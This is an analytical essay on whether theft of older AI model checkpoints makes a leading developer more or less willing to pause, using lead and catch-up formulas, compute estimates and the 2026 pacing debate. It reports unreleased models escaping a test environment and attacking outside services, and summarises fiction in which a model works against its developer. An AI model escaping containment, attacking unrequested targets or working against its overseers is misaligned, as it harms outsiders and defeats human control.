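# How the theft of older AI models changes a leading developer's incentive to pause

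## Model checkpoints, leads and pauses

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. During 2026, many of their employees, and then several of their leaders, argued that development should slow down because models were improving faster than anyone could learn to control them. A developer that slows down gives its rivals time to catch up, and the closer they are, the less time it can slow down without losing its lead. A rival that steals one of the developer's older models may become much closer overnight.

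The theft of older models could make a leading developer either less or more willing to pause. It might conclude that it can no longer risk stopping, or that racing ahead is pointless while its work keeps ending up in a rival's hands. Little published work addresses this choice, so most arguments about it have to be adapted from related problems.

### What a rival can take

A trained AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, often hundreds of billions of them. Anyone who has the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model, retrain it for new purposes and remove its safety training without the original developer's consent.

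Developers save copies of a model's weights during training, partly to guard against hardware failures. Each saved copy is a checkpoint. Further rounds of training after the main run produce more checkpoints. A lagging checkpoint is one that is older and weaker than the developer's best current model.

Older models tend to exist in more places than the newest one. A model on sale has to run on many servers, often in data centres owned by cloud companies. Developers keep old versions running because customers build products on them and dislike losing them. Researchers also keep old models to compare with new ones or to repeat experiments. The newest model may not be on sale at all. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked outside services, an incident described in a report on automated AI research by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think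 tank. The incident showed that a developer runs models its customers have never seen. Other things being equal, then, a thief is more likely to get an old model.

A rival might want more than a model's weights, and public argument about "stealing models" often conflates the possibilities. A rival that steals the leader's current weights has the same model as the leader at that point, provided it has the chips to run it. Stealing a checkpoint that is some months old helps only if the rival's own best model is worse.

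Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training better models with the same computing power. They don't immediately give the rival a model, but they improve every later training run. Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs, without taking its weights. The distiller needs its own model to train and can copy only models it can query, so a developer can prevent distillation of its newest model by not releasing it to customers. Withholding a release does much less to protect the model's weights, which are still stored on a server.

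### How long a leader can stop

A developer's lead is how far its best model is ahead of its rival's best, measured in months of progress at the frontier. A developer pauses when it stops advancing its models' capabilities but can resume later. It paces when it keeps advancing them but deliberately goes more slowly than it could.

In a delayed release, a company keeps a finished model from the public while its researchers go on using it, perhaps to build the next one. The delay costs the company revenue but doesn't shrink its lead, because its best model keeps improving internally.

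Suppose a leading developer is *L* months ahead of a rival, and the rival covers *c* months of frontier progress per calendar month. If the leader stops completely, the rival catches up after *L* ÷ *c* months, so that is the longest the leader can pause without falling behind. For example, with hypothetical figures, a leader nine months ahead of a rival that covers 1.5 months of progress per month could pause for six months.

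Pacing makes a lead last longer than a full pause does. If the leader still advances by *p* months of progress per calendar month, the gap closes by *c* − *p* months per calendar month, and the lead lasts *L* ÷ (*c* − *p*) months. At half speed, the nine-month lead lasts nine months instead of six.

A stolen checkpoint that is better than anything the rival has built cuts *L* at once. Its effect on *c* is harder to say. In the blog post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the relevant figure is how large the gap between the United States and China would be if the Americans slowed down. They split Chinese capability into a homegrown part (domestic chips, talent and data) and a part derived from the United States through means such as distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. The split matters because *c*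 may change during a pause. A rival that relies partly on the outputs of new American models will slow down when those models stop coming, but it keeps any checkpoint it has stolen.

How much this matters to a developer depends on the winner's advantage, which is how much better off the first to reach a decisive capability is than the second. A developer can pause for longer than its lead allows and lose little if that advantage is small, but if it is large, being even a few weeks behind may look intolerable.

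How much of a lead a pause uses up also depends on who takes part. If Anthropic pauses alone, it uses up its lead over both OpenAI and Chinese companies. A joint pause by the American companies leaves their order unchanged but still uses up their lead over China. A pause that included China would in principle use up nobody's lead, so long as each side could check that the other was complying.

"The leader" may be a company or a country. If a Chinese company obtained an old Anthropic model, Anthropic's lead would shrink over that company but not over OpenAI. The effect on the United States' lead would depend on how the stolen model compares with the best American model, whichever company made it.

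### The pacing debate of 2026

In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules, arguing that democratic processes, rather than any single lab, company or interest group, should decide the pace of AI. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies went further and signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were concerned about AI that does AI research, because the more of this work models take over, the faster the next models may arrive.

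IFP reads the letter as resting on three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that having the option to pace is a good response. The letter gave no specific justification for any of them. IFP found empirical support for the first claim, since the length of software tasks that models can handle has been doubling roughly every seven months, but mainly qualitative arguments for the other two.

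It also criticised "pacing" as vague and proposed its own version, in which regulators would set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research. Incentives would then shift computing power and staff from any activity that crossed a threshold to safety work or to spreading existing AI. This would be far from a pause, since AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put forward the most detailed plan on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that two developments had changed his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The second was the July incident at OpenAI, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet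 within six to twelve months.

His plan has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives independent assessors lasting, employee-like access, so that outsiders can verify what it promises about safety and pace. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
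- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and take the difficulty of verification seriously.

Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He had seen little point in the 2023 calls for a pause because people could have learned little about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones of that time, so the extra time would have been wasted. He thought today's models were worth studying, and that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk.

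He wrote that pacing within democracies would be "limited by the lead that U.S. companies have over authoritarian regimes", in a passage that Berkowitz (2026) reproduces in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. If U.S. companies slowed down by more than that lead, unpaced Chinese projects would pull ahead. This limit is a simplified version of the affordable pause, which equals the lead only if the rival covers exactly one month of frontier progress per calendar month. The pause is shorter than the lead if the rival is faster than that, and longer if it is slower.

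Other leaders answered within hours. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, spent the day arguing that slowing down lets adversaries catch up, and he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government.

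Altman said a few days later that progress would remain rapid but should be "slower than it otherwise could be", and that American competitive pressure could not justify recklessness. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

The government responded on 29 September with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists among its terms "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and a vague reference to future laws. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", while *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary.

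Basu reports no promise in the document to slow down, which may be why Meta could sign it two weeks after Zuckerberg publicly opposed a slowdown. Amodei also signed and told reporters that it was only "a start".

He returned to the subject on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing itself. The essay still rejects a full stop. Pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable", he writes, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, because the benefits are great, and because he believes that developers can build AI safely. (If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he adds, it would stop.)

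At the same time, Anthropic took some steps on its own. According to Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, it will wait 14 days before letting a new frontier model work on improving the next one, and it is delaying pretraining (the main training run) of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. These delays are short compared with the lead over China, and a company can adopt them without settling how long that lead is.

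Critics who want more than this disagree with Amodei mainly about how much time is needed. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if that failed, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China.

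Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also thinks Anthropic's safety standards are woefully inadequate. But he accepts Amodei's reply to the objection about China, which is that there are other ways to restrain China and that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

Under Amodei's plan, a slowdown without a deal with China can last only as long as the lead, so a checkpoint theft that shortened the lead would also shorten the slowdown. Lifland already considers the lead too short, so a theft would mostly give him another reason to seek a deal early, though it would also leave less room to slow down if the deal fell through.

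### Thefts on record

The best-documented copying of American models is of their outputs. In the joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026), the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation accuse six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies say the Chinese government was probably aware of this.

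The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique. They object to the scale, the extraction of capabilities that the American companies restrict, and the breach of those companies' terms of use. They also maintain that distillation is the core of the six companies' development strategy and shortens development significantly, though they do not quantify how much in their summary.

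Rivals reportedly take data from old models as well as new ones. Moonshot AI reportedly used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi-K3 and from GPT-4o to train Kimi-K2, and GPT-3 is also listed among its sources. This suggests a rival can find some use for a model well behind the frontier, although the old models may simply have been cheaper to query.

The advisory is an accusation by one side in a rivalry, and some of its dates are imprecise. It dates DeepSeek's copying to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the models it names include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were released in August and September 2025.

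The advisory's summary describes companies collecting a model's answers, which does not involve taking its weights. The summary does not establish whether any rival has taken the weights of a leading American developer. Such a theft could have gone unreported, because the thief would have good reason to keep quiet and the victim might not know.

At least one developer has acknowledged a smaller-scale leak of an older model. In January 2024, Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral AI, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of a model the company had trained some time before. The copy went to the public rather than to a particular rival.

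IFP recommends that the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and others agree on guidelines for protecting model weights from theft and test them in a government facility. The research organisation RAND has already drawn up a scale for measuring such protection, which runs from SL1 to SL5 according to the strength of the attacker a developer can withstand.

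## What a rival gains from a stolen older model

How much a stolen checkpoint shortens a developer's lead depends on the checkpoint's age and on how soon the rival can use it.

### The affordable pause after a theft

Suppose, as before, that the leader is *L* months ahead and that the rival covers *c* months of frontier progress per calendar month. The rival now steals a checkpoint that is *k* months behind the leader's best model, and needs *d* months to put it to use. The leader keeps working in the meantime, so by then the checkpoint is *k* + *d* months behind. The rival will rely on whichever model is better, the stolen one or its own. The lead after the theft is therefore the smaller of *L* and *k* + *d*, and dividing it by the catch-up speed gives the affordable pause:

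affordable pause = min(*L*, *k* + *d*) ÷ *c*

In this hypothetical example, the leader starts nine months ahead, and the stolen checkpoint is four months old and takes one month to put to use.

| Case | Lead (months) | Catch-up speed | Affordable pause (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Theft | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Theft, and the stolen model speeds up the rival's research | 5 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
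| No theft, rival short of chips | 9 | 0.53 | 17 |
| Theft, rival short of chips | 5 | 0.53 | 9.4 |

If the rival is short of chips, the leader can still pause for 9.4 months after the theft, slightly longer than it could with no theft and a rival at full speed. But the theft shortens the pause by about seven and a half months when the rival is short of chips, compared with four when the rival is at full speed, because a slower rival takes longer to close each month of the lead.

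If the developer leads by nine months and the rival needs one month to put a stolen checkpoint to use, the checkpoint must be less than eight months old to help the rival in this way.

The formula assumes that the leader keeps working until the stolen model is in use and then stops. If the leader stopped on the day of the theft, the pause would last *d* + *k* ÷ *c* months. In the example, this changes the result by less than a month.

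Few leading developers would want to pause for as long as their lead allows, since they would then have no lead left. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, Dario Amodei imagined a two-year lead and suggested spending perhaps six months of it, or a quarter, on safety. The same share of a nine-month lead is a little over two months. For a five-month lead it is just over five weeks, which is less than the six weeks by which Anthropic is already delaying its next pretraining run.

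### How long the lead is

Most published estimates of the lead in AI compare the United States with China, so from here on the rival is mainly Chinese. Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, puts the American lead at six to nine months in *America and China*, a November 2026 article in Freedom Frequency. David Sacks gave the same range in June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. Two other estimates are vaguer. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) gives "at least several months", and Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* gives "several months or more".

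The American lead may be growing. In November Washington and the American labs acted against three things Chinese developers had relied on: smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in data centres outside China, and the outputs of American models. Parekh says the lead has grown as a result, from between three and six months to nine. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper end. Both were writing within weeks of the new measures, so nine months is closer to a forecast than a measurement.

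Benchmark scores, by contrast, suggest that the gap between American and Chinese models is small. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's finding that Chinese models trailed American ones by 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. By October the gap was about 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily. Axios notes that Stanford's AI Index also suggests the American advantage has largely disappeared.

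These percentages don't translate into months. Two models can score within a few points of each other on a test that is easy for both, while one is months ahead on work the test leaves out. Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, makes this worse. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, warns that distilled models may do well on particular benchmarks and less well in general. Estimates in months are more useful for planning a pause, though they are rough.

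Neither kind of estimate covers unreleased models. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that China could well have very good private models. An American company deciding whether to pause would likewise measure its lead from its own unreleased models.

The United States' advantage in computing power suggests that its lead over China should be longer than it is. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* says the United States has ten times China's computing power and estimates that this gives it a lead of one to two years. Anthropic thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months is within reach if the United States stops chip smuggling, distillation and the renting of chips abroad. Copying and smuggled chips presumably account for part of the difference between those figures and the current lead of six to nine months.

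If the United States does close those routes, a theft of weights will shorten its lead by more. If a rival stole the four-month-old checkpoint in the example from a leader 18 months ahead, the lead would fall to five months, a loss of 13 months. A leader nine months ahead would lose only four months from the same theft.

### How old a checkpoint can be, and how soon a rival can use it

The age *k* is measured from the leader's best model, released or not, so a model on sale today may already count as a lagging checkpoint. If the American lead is six to nine months and a thief needs one month, the theft shortens the lead only if the checkpoint is less than five to eight months old. Many of the older versions that developers still run for customers are older than that.

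Free models also limit the damage. In the blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee points out that frontier weights add little if open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only a couple of months behind. The rival's "own best model" in the formula should therefore be the best model it can run, whoever made it. This matters most for a country with no strong AI companies of its own. It could matter less in future because, according to Anthropic, Chinese labs seem to be keeping their best models private.

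How long a thief needs is harder to pin down. The closest figure is Anthropic's claim that a government with a new military capability from AI can field it "in weeks, not years", but that is about a country's own model. A stolen one may come without the software its developer used to run it efficiently, and a model built for Nvidia or Google chips may run badly on Chinese ones. (Stolen aircraft designs are much harder to use, since the thief still has to build the aircraft.)

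A rival that copies a model's methods needs longer than one that steals its weights. Epoch AI imagines a lab that learns exactly how a new model works on the day of its release. The lab would still have to train its own, which might take three months, while the leader kept moving ahead. In practice, finding out what works also takes time. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team took seven months to get close to reproducing it. A thief who has the weights skips the training run, which is the main reason to expect *d* to be a month or two, though if it were three months, the example's lead would be seven months instead of five.

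### How computing power limits the rival's speed

How quickly a rival catches up depends heavily on chips, which a stolen model does not provide. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times China's computing power. A leading American lab has only about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, because American computing power is spread over several big developers.

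More computing power lets a lab run more experiments at once and use more AI models as researchers. But research speed rises less than proportionally, because some steps have to wait for others. Parrack estimates that a lab with 3.5 times a rival's computing power does research about 1.9 times as fast if their models are equally capable. That is roughly the square root of the computing advantage, so a lab would need about four times the chips to go twice as fast.

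The slower speed in the table, 0.53 months of progress per month, assumes a rival moves at 1 ÷ 1.9 of the leader's speed. This applies Parrack's estimate to a rival catching up with a leader that has stopped, a case the essay's summary does not work through.

A rival's speed depends heavily on its computing power. Epoch AI notes that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. By the same square-root rule, a lab with a tenth of the leader's computing power would make only about a third of a month of the leader's progress each month. Parrack also considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while the United States could not. If pooling brought one Chinese project level with a leading American lab, its speed would rise from 0.53 to 1, and a nine-month lead would last nine months instead of 17.

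Other estimates of the national gap are in the same range. Wang, in Freedom Frequency, estimates that it is about sevenfold, and Anthropic cites a study that estimates it would be 11-fold if the United States tightens its controls.

China's own chip production is far lower than any of these ratios suggest. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, projects that Huawei, the country's leading AI chip maker, will produce only about 4% of Nvidia's total AI computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027, even on generous assumptions. In testimony to the US Senate, Feith (2026) cited an IFP estimate that Huawei would make 1% to 2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States this year. Much of Chinese labs' computing power must therefore come from stockpiled, smuggled or rented foreign chips. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their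 main models on American chips in South-East Asia.

So the rival's speed depends partly on American policy. A rule that the US Commerce Department issued in November restricts Chinese developers' use of American chips in data centres abroad. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by a research firm, compares two ways this could go:

- **Strict enforcement.** The gap in computing power doubles from six to 12 times in 2027. By 2030 it is 17 times if China is slow to expand its chip production, and five times if it is quick.
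- **A looser deal with China.** The gap peaks at seven times in 2027 and falls to five or three times by 2030.

It stretches Parrack's estimate further to assume that the gap between labs moves in step with the gap between countries. On that assumption, a twelvefold national gap would hold the rival to about 0.46 months of progress per month, and a threefold gap would let it reach about 0.93. A nine-month lead would last about 19 months with the twelvefold gap and just under ten with the threefold gap. After the theft in the example, the lead would last about 11 months and five and a half months, respectively. On these numbers, a leader could lose as much time to pause through looser chip controls as through the theft of a four-month-old model.

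How long a rival needs to catch up also depends on how fast the leader was advancing before it paused. If AI progress has sped up since the summer of 2026, as Amodei says, a nine-month lead that includes that period contains more progress than the nine months before it, and a rival would need longer to close it with the same chips.

### Whether a rival slows when the leader stops

Epoch AI found in April that the capability gap between American and Chinese models had not changed much, and that open models trailed the frontier by a roughly constant lag. A Chinese lab that relied only on its own research, at about half the leader's speed, should instead have been falling steadily further behind.

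If a rival has kept pace with the leader even though its own research gives it only 0.53 months of progress per month, there are two possible explanations, and they predict different effects of a pause. One is that the rival gets nearly half its speed from copying others' work, such as American outputs, ideas and tools. In that case, the rival loses much of this help when the leader stops, and it slows towards 0.53 months of progress per month.

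The other explanation, which Epoch AI offers tentatively, is that the capability gap has held steady because the gap in computing power has. On this view, a Chinese lab with enough chips builds roughly what an American lab built some months earlier. Its progress follows the growth of its computing power, so an American pause would hardly slow it, and *c* would stay near 1. The same theft would leave room for a pause of five months on this view and 9.4 months on the copying view.

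The essay mtslive, in *America First*, makes the strongest version of the copying argument. The author argues that if Chinese progress depends on public American models, slowing those models might slow the whole world without a treaty. Chinese labs could race to keep up and still be unable to take the lead. The author calls this speculation and wants someone to measure how much of each new non-American model derives from public American ones.

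The November restrictions may provide some evidence. If Chinese labs fall sharply behind in 2027, that would show they depended on American help, but not which kind, because Washington and the American labs restricted chips and model outputs at the same time.

Even if a rival relies heavily on copying, it would not slow as soon as the leader paused. It could keep learning from models that are already public, and it may already have collected large amounts of their output. But copying alone would not take it past the models it can copy. Epoch AI considers three ways for labs with few chips to compete (inventing better methods, reproducing other labs' methods, and training on stronger models' outputs) and concludes that only invention gives them a chance of overtaking the leader. A rival would therefore probably move fast early in a pause and slow down as it approached the leader's best public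 model. To pass that model, it would have to work out for itself whatever separates the public model from the private one.

A thief keeps the stolen checkpoint and can produce as much training material from it as the thief's chips allow. The thief doesn't need a huge amount. Epoch AI says that about four billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, while MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

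Training on a stolen model's outputs is a poor way to build a better model. Smaller models trained this way usually end up weaker than the original, and often much weaker if they are very small. Distillation would mainly help the thief make versions of the stolen model that cost less to run. The thief's own researchers would have to close the remaining *k*-month gap between the stolen model and the leader's best.

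### What a stolen model adds to research

A rival might use the stolen model to do AI research, which Banerjee sees as the greatest value of a theft. In a made-up example, OpenAI has an unreleased GPT-8 that makes its AI research five times faster. A lagging state that steals the model and runs it internally might speed up its own research fivefold, which would make it far easier to leap ahead. A model that doesn't speed up AI research is probably worth less to a thief.

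Assessments of how much AI now helps with AI research vary by source and date. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged the help "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", and expected that to change within a few years. By September Amodei was naming it as the main cause of the recent acceleration. Rhodium Group wrote in December that models could not yet build their successors without human help, but might be close to doing so.

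If AI only recently became very useful for research, the formula misses one way a checkpoint's age matters. Stealing either of two checkpoints made a few months apart might shorten the lead by a similar amount, but only the newer one could do serious research. A rival that stole a model from before the summer of 2026 would then close some of the gap but wouldn't progress much faster afterward.

A speed-up to 1.5 months of progress per month, as in the example, looks too high for a Chinese lab with present chips, mainly because AI researchers also need computing power. A lab with less of it can run fewer copies of the stolen model and fewer of the experiments those copies propose. Parrack's figure of 1.9 already assumes that both sides have equally capable models, so even a lab that stole the leader's best model would make only about 0.53 months of progress per month through its own research.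 Before the theft, with weaker models, it would have been slower still.

The theft therefore hurts the leader more than the table suggests. If the weaker models had limited the rival to 0.35 months of progress per month, a nine-month lead would have lasted almost 26 months. After the theft, with the rival progressing at 0.53 months per month, a five-month lead lasts 9.4 months.

A catch-up speed of 1.5 seems more plausible for a rival American company, or for a Chinese project that pooled enough chips. A lab might also reach that speed because it knows what the leader has already achieved. According to Epoch AI, several developers produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, sometimes with several times less training compute.

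The rival may also have already been using the model. Anthropic says that Chinese labs use American models as tools in their own AI research. Stealing a model they could already use through ordinary or fraudulent accounts would add little to their research, at least until the developer shut them out. An unreleased model would add more, and so would any stolen model once American companies succeed in keeping Chinese users off their services, because the thief could keep using it.

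### What old weights leave out

In a post described by its author as hastily written, Banerjee says that weights show a model's architecture (the layout of its calculations) but little else about how the developer made it. However, if the developer trained the model on its own internal documents, the thief might get trade secrets out of it simply by asking. Banerjee adds that a thief good enough to take the weights has probably taken many algorithmic secrets as well.

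Stolen weights don't give a rival the leader's next model. If the leader keeps working, the stolen checkpoint falls further behind the leader's best model each month, and a pause stops that gap from growing. To improve on the checkpoint, the rival has to train it further, which takes chips, data and skill. Epoch AI thinks developers need large-scale training by trial and error, in environments built for the purpose, to get strong reasoning from a model. Stolen weights give a rival a better starting point for that work, but not the chips or training environments it requires.

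A state might want old weights for reasons other than catching up. Banerjee suggests that it could strip out the safety training and use the model for mass surveillance or weapons development. Selling the model looks less attractive. Other states might pay more than $100 million for a copy, but Banerjee doubts it would be worth that to them. A state such as Russia also lacks the chips to undercut OpenAI in selling public access.

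China may care most about being able to use a slightly older model widely. Astral Codex Ten describes a strategy it calls "fast follow", in which China accepts being one or two years behind in models, keeps the gap from growing by smuggling chips and stealing technology, and tries to win by putting AI into robots, drones and factories sooner. A stolen model would suit that plan even if it never helped China reach the frontier, so the length of the lead does not fully measure what the leader has lost.

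Chips limit this use too. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if another state can take most of it overnight by stealing weights or methods, or by distillation. But the United States would still have about nine times the computing power, so it could run roughly nine times as many AI workers even if both countries had equally good models. Parrack concludes that the United States could give up some of its lead for safety and security, since its larger computing power would let it rebuild that lead.

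If the leader paused until the rival caught up, then resumed at full speed while the rival continued at an estimated 0.53 of that speed, its lead would grow by a little under half a month each month. Regaining a nine-month lead would take about 19 months. The leader could accept that delay if the winner's advantage were small, or if decisive capabilities were still several years away.

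## The case that theft makes a developer less willing to pause

A developer is less likely to pause after a rival steals one of its models. It will pause only while it expects to stay ahead of its rivals, and the theft shortens the time it can expect to do so. Pausing also does little for safety if the rival keeps working with the stolen model.

This argument is strongest when the rival steals the leader's current model and the leader thinks coming second would be a disaster. It is weaker when the stolen model is older. The claim that a pause achieves little while a rival carries on is mostly wrong for short pauses.

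### Whether developers pause only while they are ahead

AI leaders often talk as if competition limits their ability to pause. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that executives and researchers increasingly see a race they can't safely slow on their own, so they are urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain everyone. Similarly, Amodei's plan would have democracies slow down only for as long as their lead over China lasts. A company that won't slow down alone with a nine-month lead is unlikely to do so if theft cuts that lead to five months.

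Companies do sometimes accept short delays, such as Anthropic's six-week delay to its next pretraining run, which would still be possible if theft cut a nine-month lead to five months. Theft mainly discourages pauses that would use up most of the lead.

A developer might also pause because it fears its own next model, as Amodei says Anthropic would. A leading developer with that fear has little reason to care who is ahead.

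An agreement between rivals would also change a developer's incentive to pause. In July the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, proposed delaying superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything) until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would slow research, make labs more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries. No developer has a 14-year lead, so the delay would need rivals to take part. If they did, a developer's lead would no longer limit how long it could pause, and a theft would matter mainly through its effect on the negotiations.

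### How much time a theft takes away

In an online debate among AI safety researchers about protecting models from theft, one participant gave a numerical example. Company X has a model that can do about 90% of AI research tasks, and X knows that its rival, Y, has a copy. At full speed, X needs four months to train a much better model and another four to get from there to something close to superintelligence. Y has a fifth of X's computing power, so the example assumes that each step takes Y five times as long, or 20 months.

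X is 80% confident that each of Y's steps would take between 5 and 80 months. Without X's model, Y would need about 18 months to build one as good, with a range of 12 to 24.

X plans for the low end of these ranges. After the theft, it counts on only five months before Y might have superintelligence, instead of 17 (12 plus five). Since X needs eight months at full speed, 17 months would let it spend more than half its computing power on safety and give it over a year to negotiate with Y. With five months, it might lose even at full speed.

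The five-month figure seems to be a mistake, because the range of five to 80 months is for a single step and Y has to take two. The low end for both steps is ten months, or more if their lengths are unrelated, because both are then unlikely to be unusually short. If Y needs ten months, X is still likely to win at full speed, and could lose only if its own work went slowly while Y's went fast.

The assumption that speed rises in proportion to computing power errs in the other direction, by making Y too slow. By Parrack's square-root rule, a company with a fifth of the chips would be only about 2.2 times slower. Each of Y's steps would then take at least 2.2 months, and the two together at least 4.5 or so, which is close to the original five. But Parrack's rule is about research, and a large training run depends more directly on chips, so the true figure is probably between 4.5 and ten months.

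| How X estimates its minimum time | After the theft (months) | Without the theft (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5 | 17 |
| Both steps counted | 10 | 22 |
| Both steps counted, with the square-root rule | 4.5 | 16.5 |

X loses 12 months to the theft in every version, because 12 months is the shortest time X thinks Y would need to build the model itself.

The example assumes that Y has X's best model. Suppose Y steals the previous one instead, which is a full step behind. Y must then take the missing step itself, which takes about 20 months on the example's figures. Y could have built an equally good model alone in about 18 months, so the theft probably doesn't help it. But a cautious X plans for the low end of the estimates, where Y takes the missing step in five months instead of needing 12 to build the model alone. With both later steps counted, X's minimum time then falls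 from 22 months to 15.

How much this matters depends on how bad each side thinks losing would be. In the example, each country thinks losing would be only somewhat better than extinction, because a rival with superintelligence could undermine its nuclear deterrent or overturn its political system. Neither can check whether the other is keeping a promise to spend half its computing power on safety. The participant who gave the example expects two companies to fear each other much less than two countries would, and accepts that theft matters less if the last steps need an enormous amount of computing power. Another participant thought that not knowing what a rival has could itself speed up a race.

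### When the developer tightens security after a theft

A scenario from the same online debate is closer to the theft of an older model. A lab with weak security builds a model, mainly for commercial reasons, that makes AI research perhaps ten times faster. China steals it at once, and the US government then secures the lab. China can't steal later models, but its research is now much faster, so the US government races towards AI much smarter than humans to stay ahead.

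In this scenario, the leader has two reasons to race. The stolen model is soon out of date, but it speeds up the rival's research, so the lead shrinks faster during any pause. The leader's new security also lets it keep whatever it builds next, which makes the next model more valuable to it. The participant who proposed the scenario thinks that if the lab had been secure earlier, the United States would have had a larger lead and a better negotiating position, and could probably have delayed vastly superhuman AI for longer.

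The tenfold speed-up is the weakest part, because a Chinese lab would have far fewer chips to run the model on. The scenario also limits the government to racing or falling behind, although a modest slowdown might not use up the remaining lead.

Securing the lab might also force a pause, since a lab can't easily rebuild its security while working at full speed. The scenario's author doubted this would happen in practice, and thought such a pause would come too early because it would be better to pause once the lab already had AI that could transform the world.

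### A theft and a slowdown in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed forecast, written as fiction, that includes a theft and a later decision on whether to slow down. Its co-author Lifland wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does. By November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues said that 2027 had been the most likely year in their forecasts and that their median dates were somewhat later.

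In mid-2026 the fictional American company OpenBrain leads its main Chinese rival, DeepCent, by about six months. DeepCent is short of chips and falling behind on algorithms. Chinese intelligence thinks it can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten security. China's leaders must decide whether to steal the current model, Agent-1, now or wait for a better one and risk being locked out.

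They wait, and in February 2027 they steal Agent-2, which has tripled the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. The thieves use an insider's credentials to copy about 4% of the model from each of roughly 25 servers, finishing in under two hours. A monitoring system detects the unusual traffic and alerts the company, which tells the White House.

The US government responds by adding military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team to protect the next model, and by launching cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage. Both countries move forces around Taiwan, and OpenBrain continues at full speed.

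By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, so the stolen model is two generations old. DeepCent has improved on the stolen model and is only two months behind, although it works at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it lacks chips. OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company and wants to shelve it. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and a unilateral pause could give China the lead.

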